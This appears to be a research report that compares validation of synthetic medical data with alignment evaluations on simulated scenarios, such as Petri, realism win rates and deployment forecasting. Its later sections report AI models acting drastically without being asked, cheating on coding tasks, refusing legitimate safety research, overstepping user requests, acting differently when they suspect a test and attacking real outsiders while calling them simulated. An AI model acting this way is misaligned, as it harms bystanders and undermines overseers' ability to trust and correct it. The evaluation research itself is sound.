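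Fixed limits stop developers from adjusting the standard to fit their results, and they make studies easier to compare. Companies would also know how much evidence to collect. Guitart (2026), in *A call for principle-based acceptance of synthetic patients*, argues that uncertainty about how much they need could delay new treatments. Yalic, in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a 2025 white paper for the European data association BDVA, also calls for shared benchmarks.

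Kahaki and colleagues, the FDA scientists behind the ScoreCard, doubt that universal limits are appropriate, because the meaning of a score depends on the features measured, the kind of image and its use. *OmniSynth* (2026) supports this with an experiment on health records that tested quality measures by damaging generated data in controlled steps. Overall scores fell as they should, but some classifier-based measures were unstable. The paper recommends using scores to compare generated datasets within one setting, not as absolute standards across settings.

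The 5% limit allows losses that are not obviously harmless. If a classifier's AUROC falls by 5%, from 0.95 to about 0.90, the chance that it ranks a random healthy patient above a random sick one nearly doubles, from 5% to almost 10%. If another classifier's AUROC falls by 5%, from 0.60 to 0.57, that classifier loses 30% of its margin over guessing.

The rule also doesn't account for uncertainty unless developers apply it to the whole confidence interval. The pneumonia classifier trained on Nano Banana's X-rays would pass with a loss of 3.4%, although its interval included a loss of almost 8%.

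The FDA scientists and Ortuño and colleagues disagree less than they appear to. The FDA scientists accept limits for a particular use. *The Scorecard for Synthetic Medical Data Evaluation and Reporting* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which real patient data score between 80 and 85 for coverage, so generated data would count as good from 80, moderate from 70 and low below that. Ortuño and colleagues apply the 5% limit to prediction but state that no universal limit exists for privacy. A reasonable compromise is to require every study to set its limits in advance and justify them, but to let the numbers differ between studies.

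### What regulators have said

The EU AI Act is legally binding and, as adopted in 2024, its Article 10 requires data for training, validating and testing high-risk AI to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Many AI medical devices count as high-risk, but these duties were not due to apply to them before August 2027. The article sets no numerical limits. It mentions synthetic data only in a rule on bias, under which developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias only if they cannot do so with other data, including synthetic data.

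As of June 2025, the United States had no specific law on the safe use of synthetic data, according to *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (Hendricks-Sturrup, Emmott and Nafie, 2025). General laws still apply, so healthcare organisations covered by the Affordable Care Act's anti-discrimination rules, for example, could face penalties if they rely on algorithms that cause discriminatory harm.

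Medical devices also need to meet US legal standards for safety and effectiveness, and the FDA publishes guidance on how to show this. Its main document on AI devices is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft that covers data management, validation and monitoring. Guidance does not bind companies, so "should" in it means a recommendation. In the draft, the FDA encourages companies to talk to it early if they use novel validation methods, which could well include testing on generated patients.

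The draft was still not final in October 2026, when the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI. In August, it asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that contain generative AI (FDA, 2026). How to oversee those devices is a separate question from whether a company may train or test an ordinary classifier on generated data.

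Guitart's comparison of regulators lists the ScoreCard's seven criteria as the FDA's, although the ScoreCard is research and sets no requirements.

The UK's regulator, the MHRA, published considerations on synthetic data for AI medical devices in 2025 with the PHG Foundation, a health policy organisation. Guitart groups the criteria in this and a related publication under representativeness, fidelity, utility and transparency. These criteria protect privacy mainly through secure access, whereas the ScoreCard includes formal privacy measures. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues report that the MHRA's research data service wants to test whether generated patients can enlarge a study or serve as its control group.

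The European Medicines Agency (EMA) deals mainly with medicines, while independent organisations called notified bodies assess most higher-risk medical devices in the EU. Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues report that a draft EMA paper on AI mentions synthetic data as a way to protect privacy and improve a model's performance. This does not mean the EMA accepts generated patients as proof that a treatment works.

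Baschet and colleagues found no harmonised criteria for accepting generated patient data in evaluations of health products. They write that, as of 2025, regulators did not broadly trust such data as stand-alone evidence, and that findings based on it needed confirmation in real data. Guitart, citing earlier work, reports that no drug or device had been registered based mainly on synthetic data.

### Principle-based acceptance and "synthetic trust"

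Guitart, who works for the Barcelona company M47 Labs, wants regulators to start accepting generated patients in clinical trials if companies can satisfy five principles:

- The generated patients represent the real population.
- They serve a purpose that conventional methods cannot.
- The results hold up when the company repeats the generation.
- Nobody can identify a real patient from the data.
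- The company documents the whole process.

In its submission, the company would describe the real source patients, the generated patients and the evidence that the generated ones are fit for purpose. For example, Guitart recommends comparing patients from different kinds of generator, so that the result doesn't depend on one method's errors.

The case for this approach is strongest in rare diseases. There may be too few patients for a normal trial, and giving some of them a placebo may be unethical. Generated patients could supplement the control group. Guitart argues that regulators should test a neural network's output against real patients, because nobody can verify the network equation by equation.

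Koul and colleagues warn of "synthetic trust", their term for unwarranted confidence in AI models trained on generated data. A large dataset looks comprehensive even when it comes from very few people, as in their example of 1,000 patient records generated from ten Native American patients.

Suppose four of the ten responded to a treatment. The estimated response rate is 40%, with a margin of error of roughly 30 percentage points. If 400 of the 1,000 generated patients respond, a standard calculation gives a margin of 3 points. The result looks ten times as precise, although the generated patients add no new information about Native American patients. As with 3S Testing, learning from other patients helps only if the small group resembles them, and ten patients are too few to establish that.

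This is a serious problem for Guitart's proposal, because generated patients are most attractive where there are too few real ones to check them against. Guitart recognises part of the problem: training on synthetic data and testing on real data cannot validate a kind of patient missing from the source data. For those cases, Guitart asks for evidence of medical plausibility, comparison with outside data where possible, and a higher standard of proof overall. Koul and colleagues would use data that miss such details only for exploratory analysis and, where possible, recruit more people from the missing groups.

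Koul and colleagues have the better argument on small groups, since documentation can't make up for missing patients. Guitart's approach is more promising when a company has records from many earlier patients and wants to protect their privacy or reuse the records as a comparison group. Even then, the analysis has to reflect the number of real patients used to generate the data.

Both proposals lack direct evidence. Koul and colleagues infer overconfidence from known human biases, such as the tendency to defer to automated results, but do not measure how often it occurs with generated data. They also exclude images and text from their argument. Guitart acknowledges that no company has tried the proposal in a real submission and that nobody has calibrated its limits. One limit, a disclosure risk below 9%, comes from guidance on publishing clinical data. Guitart also recommends distance-based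 privacy tests, although Yao and colleagues found that datasets could pass such tests and still reveal who was in the training data.

### What to disclose

Readers of a validation report need enough detail to see where the generated data could mislead them. Zamzmi and colleagues propose a card for each dataset that covers the data's origin, intended use, quality scores, performance on a task, expert review and known biases. The card also describes the real reference data, including the hospitals, dates, scanners, patient characteristics and qualifications of the people who labelled the data. A high similarity score means little if the reference patients differ from the patients the clinical model will be used for.

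Koul and colleagues would add the ratio of generated to real cases and any known gaps, such as a lack of patients with the most severe stage of kidney disease. Developers should report the ratio for each important group, because an overall ratio of one to one can hide a group with ten real patients and 1,000 generated ones. Koul and colleagues also want developers to publish the generator's source code and settings. Developers who use a commercial image generator usually can't do this, so they should at least report its version, the prompts, the date and what they don't know about its training data.

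The report should include the decision record with its original limits and explain any later changes. It should also state how many generators, datasets and mixing ratios the developers tried, and how many generated cases they discarded and why. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether a good result came from the only attempt or was the best of 20.

Like He and colleagues, Hendricks-Sturrup and colleagues recommend labelling every generated item. They also advise researchers to confirm any new association they find in generated data by checking it in real data that was not used to train the generator.

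### What monitoring can correct

Performance can change after deployment, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Koul and colleagues recommend an alert when accuracy on real patients drops below the level measured on generated data. But if the generated test was too easy, the alert may go off on the first day, even though nothing has changed. Accuracy in the final test on real patients is a better baseline.

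False alarms are easier to monitor than missed cases because doctors examine the patients the classifier flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients have a collapsed lung, and the classifier detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients. That leaves 20 missed cases among about 9,400 unflagged X-rays. If radiologists review a random 500 of these X-rays, they will find about one missed case. Hospitals can find more by also searching patients' later scans and diagnoses.

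When monitoring reveals a problem, developers may be able to adjust the alarm threshold, recalibrate the risks or retrain the classifier on data from new patients. In the United States, the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), explains how to plan for such updates in advance. The manufacturer submits a plan of future changes together with the device. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed updates without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan's steps for data, training and testing.

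Monitoring is a poor substitute for testing rare groups beforehand. A hospital that sees five patients of a certain kind each year would take years to notice that the classifier fails on them. Monitoring also can't undo a privacy leak. If the hospital in the example had released its generated X-rays, it could have removed the images of the three copied patients from its website, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

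## What the clinical evidence implies for alignment evaluations

An alignment evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves as its developers intend, for example without deceiving users. Waiting for serious misbehaviour in ordinary use would be slow and possibly dangerous, so researchers generate situations in which it could happen. As when a hospital tests a classifier on generated X-rays, the result is useful only if it also holds outside the test.

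### What Petri generates

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, simulates everything in such a test except the replies of the model being tested, called the target. A researcher writes a seed instruction that describes in plain language what to test. A language model called the auditor then writes the target's system prompt, plays the user, and invents tools and their results. If the target searches a company's email, for instance, the auditor writes the emails. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it for deception, power-seeking and other behaviour.

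Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Meridian Labs' documentation, *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made seeds.

Researchers can change one element of a scenario at a time, much as they would edit a chest drain out of an X-ray. In one set of scenarios, the model being tested found evidence of wrongdoing while doing routine work for a fictional company. Anthropic found that the model's decision to report the company depended heavily on how much freedom to act the system prompt gave it and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report companies for harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. These models may have been following a familiar story pattern instead of weighing the harm. That would be a shortcut, like relying on the drain to read the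 X-ray.

Most of the clinical checks have a counterpart in these tests.

| Clinical check | Question for an alignment evaluation |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Does the transcript look like ordinary use, especially to the model under test? |
| Label fidelity | Does the scenario still test the behaviour it is meant to test? |
| Mix of cases | How common are such situations in ordinary use? |
| Leakage | Did the model see these scenarios, or descriptions of them, in training? |
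| Validation of the grader | Does the judge agree with human experts? |
| External validation | Does the model behave the same way after release? |

Petri's mix of cases isn't designed to be representative. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) points out that the absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could provoke a given behaviour, and that this number is largely arbitrary. A deception score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model will deceive users. The simulated users are another source of error, since the simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' study did not predict how people would fare with the same models.

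### The realism win rate

How a generated scenario appears to the model under test matters most, because the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. Evaluation awareness means a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Researchers can search the model's reasoning for statements of this belief, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

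In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave a language model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test transcript. If it can't tell them apart, the rate should be about 50%.

The researchers had Petri produce 50 coding sessions in which the target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not complete the task honestly. The realism win rate was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% when the auditor could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The target cheated about as often in both conditions. More realism therefore doesn't always change the result, although a model might change its behaviour only when it assigns a very low probability to being tested.

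As with FID, the score needs a baseline from real data. When Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with each other, conversations containing harmful requests won less often than ordinary coding sessions. A perfectly faithful test of harmful requests could therefore score below 50%.

Menon found that two judge models favoured whichever transcript they saw second. The order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Sonnet 4.5 judged, and by 7 to 9 points when the more capable Opus 4.5 did. The judges were much better at telling generated transcripts from real ones when they rated each transcript separately. In those ratings, none of the ten generated transcripts scored higher than any real one, whereas in paired comparisons Sonnet 4.5 preferred the generated transcript 28% to 45% of the time, even with the order balanced. A single win rate is therefore hard to interpret.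 Differences between win rates are more informative if the judge, the real transcripts and the balance of orders stay the same.

Human raters can be much more generous. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), they gave the scenarios in an alignment benchmark an average of 4.10 out of 5 for "overall realism". That figure averages five ratings, including how clear the user's intention was and how important it was for an AI model to handle the situation well. The two ratings closest to realism were lower, at 3.86 for plausibility and 3.91 for naturalness. It's hard to say whether these are good scores without ratings of real conversations on the same scale. They also don't show whether a model would recognise the scenarios as tests, because a person may find a conversation natural and overlook a detail that a model would notice.

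### When a more realistic test is a different test

A scenario can lose its label fidelity when researchers make it more realistic. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a filter that sent implausible actions back to the auditor. Together, these changes reduced stated evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. After reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that this was probably because the opportunity to misbehave now came later, surrounded by routine material, and some models missed it. A model may therefore score low on such a test only because it didn't notice the opportunity.

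Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (September 2026) measured this trade-off directly in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. For every step of a scenario, the auditor drafted four versions. A copy of the target model criticised each one, the auditor revised it, and they repeated this once. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. The researchers tested the method on four models with 149 seeds.

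| Target model | Realism win rate, standard Petri | Realism win rate, new method | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

Even after the improvement, Opus 4.8 picked out the test in 93% of pairs. Copies of the same model also gave the feedback, chose the versions and judged the final transcripts, so part of the gain may be specific to that model's judgments. But separate judge models found fewer statements of suspicion in the targets' reasoning, which suggests that the gain was at least partly real.

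Adherence to the seed fell for all four models, most of all for GPT-5.5, which dropped from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers traced this drop to GPT-5.5's feedback. About 9% of its critiques mentioned the purpose of the test, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's, so its feedback often steered the auditor towards a more ordinary conversation that no longer tested the intended behaviour. The realism gains persisted among seeds where adherence stayed about the same.

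The new scenarios also provoked different misbehaviour. Under standard Petri, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to turn to. The more realistic scenarios never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns within the company instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the realistic scenarios. It had refused openly harmful requests under standard Petri, but it often went along with harm that the auditor placed inside routine work. A single score for concerning behaviour would hide that the two versions of the test measured partly different things.

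Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computation for longer audits with more attempts. The worst transcripts from these audits showed more concerning behaviour than the refined ones but were less realistic. Longer audits are therefore better for finding failures, as edited X-rays are, but realism matters more for predicting how the model will behave in use.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

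A test can look unusual because the simulation is poor or because the situation itself is unusual. Souly, Kirk and colleagues separated these two causes in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wanted to know whether models working as research assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research. Its researchers extended Petri with a close imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They also collected records of AISI staff using the real tool and had the simulation recreate those everyday tasks.

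The models did little better than chance at telling the recreated tasks from the real records, and the best was right 62% of the time. They still easily recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests. The simulated tools and users were therefore convincing enough, but the high stakes revealed the test. Better simulation can't remove that clue without changing what the test is about. The clue may do no harm, though, if the model would be equally suspicious of the same situation in real use. The important measure is the difference between how often the model suspects a test during evaluation and how often it does so in deployment.

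Souly and colleagues found no clear sabotage by any of the four models they tested. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but human reviewers judged every flagged transcript they checked to be a false alarm, usually because the model had a reasonable excuse for doing something suboptimal. Reviewing only flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the grader misses. The researchers also found it hard to tune the grader because they had no confirmed example of sabotage.

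Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with the simulated safety research. The researchers later saw similar refusals while using Claude for their own work, but only twice, so this external validation is small and anecdotal.

Judges in other suites need checking too. Petrova and Burden compared theirs with human raters on 50 scenarios. The scores agreed well, with a correlation of 0.84, but the reasons often differed. Agreement on which signs of misbehaviour a transcript contained had an F1 score of only 0.11 out of 1. A judge can therefore give scores similar to people's without identifying the same problems.

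### Continuing a real session

Researchers can start from a real scenario rather than invent one, as developers do when they edit a patient's X-ray. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each off partway and had an auditor write what happened next, to test whether models would do more than the user had asked. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, and the researchers check whether the model starts changing things anyway.

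For ten of the sessions, a judge compared the original and its continuations with other real sessions. The originals had a win rate of 0.43 and the continuations 0.42, while scenarios that Petri built from scratch on the same themes scored 0.29. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between continuations and originals ran from −0.040 to +0.015, so a large loss of realism is unlikely. But the judge also saw the real opening, and the auditor added at most three exchanges, so much of each transcript was real. This may have hidden flaws in the generated part.

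Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next-highest of the three models tested. This fits a warning from its developer, Moonshot, that the model can be excessively proactive.

### Forecasting behaviour after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (July 2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI compared test results with what models did after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, removed identifying information, cut off each conversation after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted how often these replies showed each kind of misbehaviour, and the researchers used that rate as their forecast of the rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

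The simulated conversations gave the new model few signs that it was being tested. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of that for real ones.

OpenAI had previously relied partly on adversarially selected prompts, which are real prompts that had already led earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared the simulation with these prompts on 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the adversarial prompts' six misses were ties in which neither model produced any extremist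 content. Excluding those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the adversarial prompts in 7 of 10. Most of the comparisons were retrospective, and GPT-5.4 was the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes.

The simulation did less well against a simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour exactly as often as the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this baseline for 11 of the 20, but no more accurate on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. Assuming no change works well when rates change little, but developers cannot use it to anticipate a new problem.

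The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

### Where the forecast errors came from

Williams and colleagues split each error into two parts, much like the split into mix and difficulty errors for generated X-rays. Let F be the forecast, based on GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's time. Let S be the rate when GPT-5.4 answers conversations from its own time in the same simulation, and P its actual rate after release. Then

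F / P = (F / S) × (S / P)

F / S measures the effect of using older conversations, so it corresponds to the mix error. S / P compares simulated with real replies to the same mix of conversations, so it corresponds to the difficulty error. The two ratios multiply, so an error that doubles the forecast cancels one that halves it.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than about 2.5-fold. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for an error of at least eightfold (21 / 2.5). The researchers suspect that their software for producing replies differed from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this. Sampling more conversations would not have reduced the error, just as generating more X-rays doesn't help when the generated cases are too easy.

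Developers can calculate S for a new model only after release, but they can run the same check on the model already in use. If GPT-5.2's simulated replies to its own conversations show much less calculator hacking than its real ones, the environment is probably causing the difference, and the forecast for the next model deserves little trust. A correction measured on the current model may not apply exactly to the next one, since the size of the error could differ between models.

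Models that use many tools are harder to simulate, because their next step depends on files and websites that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When that model had no additional information, its simulated sessions were mistaken for real ones in 11.6% of comparisons. The figure rose to 49.5% when it had the original session, the code as it was at the time, records of other tool calls and read-only access to network services.

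Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In 64% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

### How many conversations it takes

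Even a perfect simulation can miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent replies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p.

| Rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of at least one case |
|---|---|
| 35.2 per 100,000 (actual rate of calculator hacking) | 8,500 |
| 1.7 per 100,000 (forecast rate) | 176,000 |
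| 1 per 10 million | 30 million |

An unfaithful environment therefore makes a behaviour harder to discover and measure. There would be about 18 cases of calculator hacking in 50,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The same number of simulated conversations would contain less than one case on average, with a 43% chance of containing none. These figures also assume that the grader recognises every case.

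A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest including more of the situations in which failures are likely, then correcting for their overrepresentation. This correction has the same limits as reweighting rare types of collapsed lung.

### Where the analogy fails

A classifier gives the same X-ray the same score in a test set and in a hospital, but a language model may change its behaviour in response to signs that it is being tested. The error in an alignment evaluation therefore depends on the model as well as on the scenario.

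Suppose model A misbehaves in 10% of risky situations when it thinks they are real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in 80% of evaluations and 5% of real situations. Its measured rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%, but its true rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%. Model B misbehaves in 5% of risky situations whether or not it suspects a test. A therefore scores better than B in the evaluation, although it misbehaves almost twice as often in real situations.

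In the robot control test reported in *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% otherwise. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made it safer. The model may be more suspicious when the hazard is obvious, and it might have avoided obvious hazards anyway. Developers also can't correct the score just by discarding every transcript that mentions a test, because the remaining scenarios may differ from the discarded ones, and the model may have suspected a test in them without saying so.

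Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In another *SayDo* episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation and that the evaluators probably wanted it to carry out the hazardous instruction, which it then did. The effects of test awareness vary in size and direction between models, according to the literature summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), so there is no general correction factor. One study cited in that summary found that adding or removing statements of suspicion in models' reasoning had at most small effects on their answers.

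Both problems can arise in the same evaluation. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people who had nothing to do with the test, while stating that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 fully simulated scenarios to see whether other models would also attack outsiders (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 attacked them in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

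GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it thought the targets were real. Anthropic's newer models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect an alignment evaluation, so their low rates could reflect caution during a test instead of better alignment. Astra's 32% rate may therefore be too high, and the 0% rate among Anthropic's newer models too low. But a model can be wrong when it says it is in a simulation, as Mythos 5 was in July. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

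Clinical researchers can correct for a misleading test by using a sample of real cases, but for the most serious kinds of AI misbehaviour, such as sabotaging safety research, there may be no confirmed real cases. Researchers can't safely collect them, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to prevent. If they find no sabotage in 300 independent runs of a scenario, they can rule out a rate above about 1% for that scenario, but they still don't know how the model would behave where it was confident that nobody would catch it.

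Real incidents can partly fill this gap. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of the July session from just before an attack, added evidence that the target was a real person outside the test, and let Mythos 5 continue with simulated tools. It kept attacking even with 16 such additions, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. Because the experiment starts from a real session, it is strong evidence about why that attack happened, but a single incident can't show how often such attacks would occur elsewhere.
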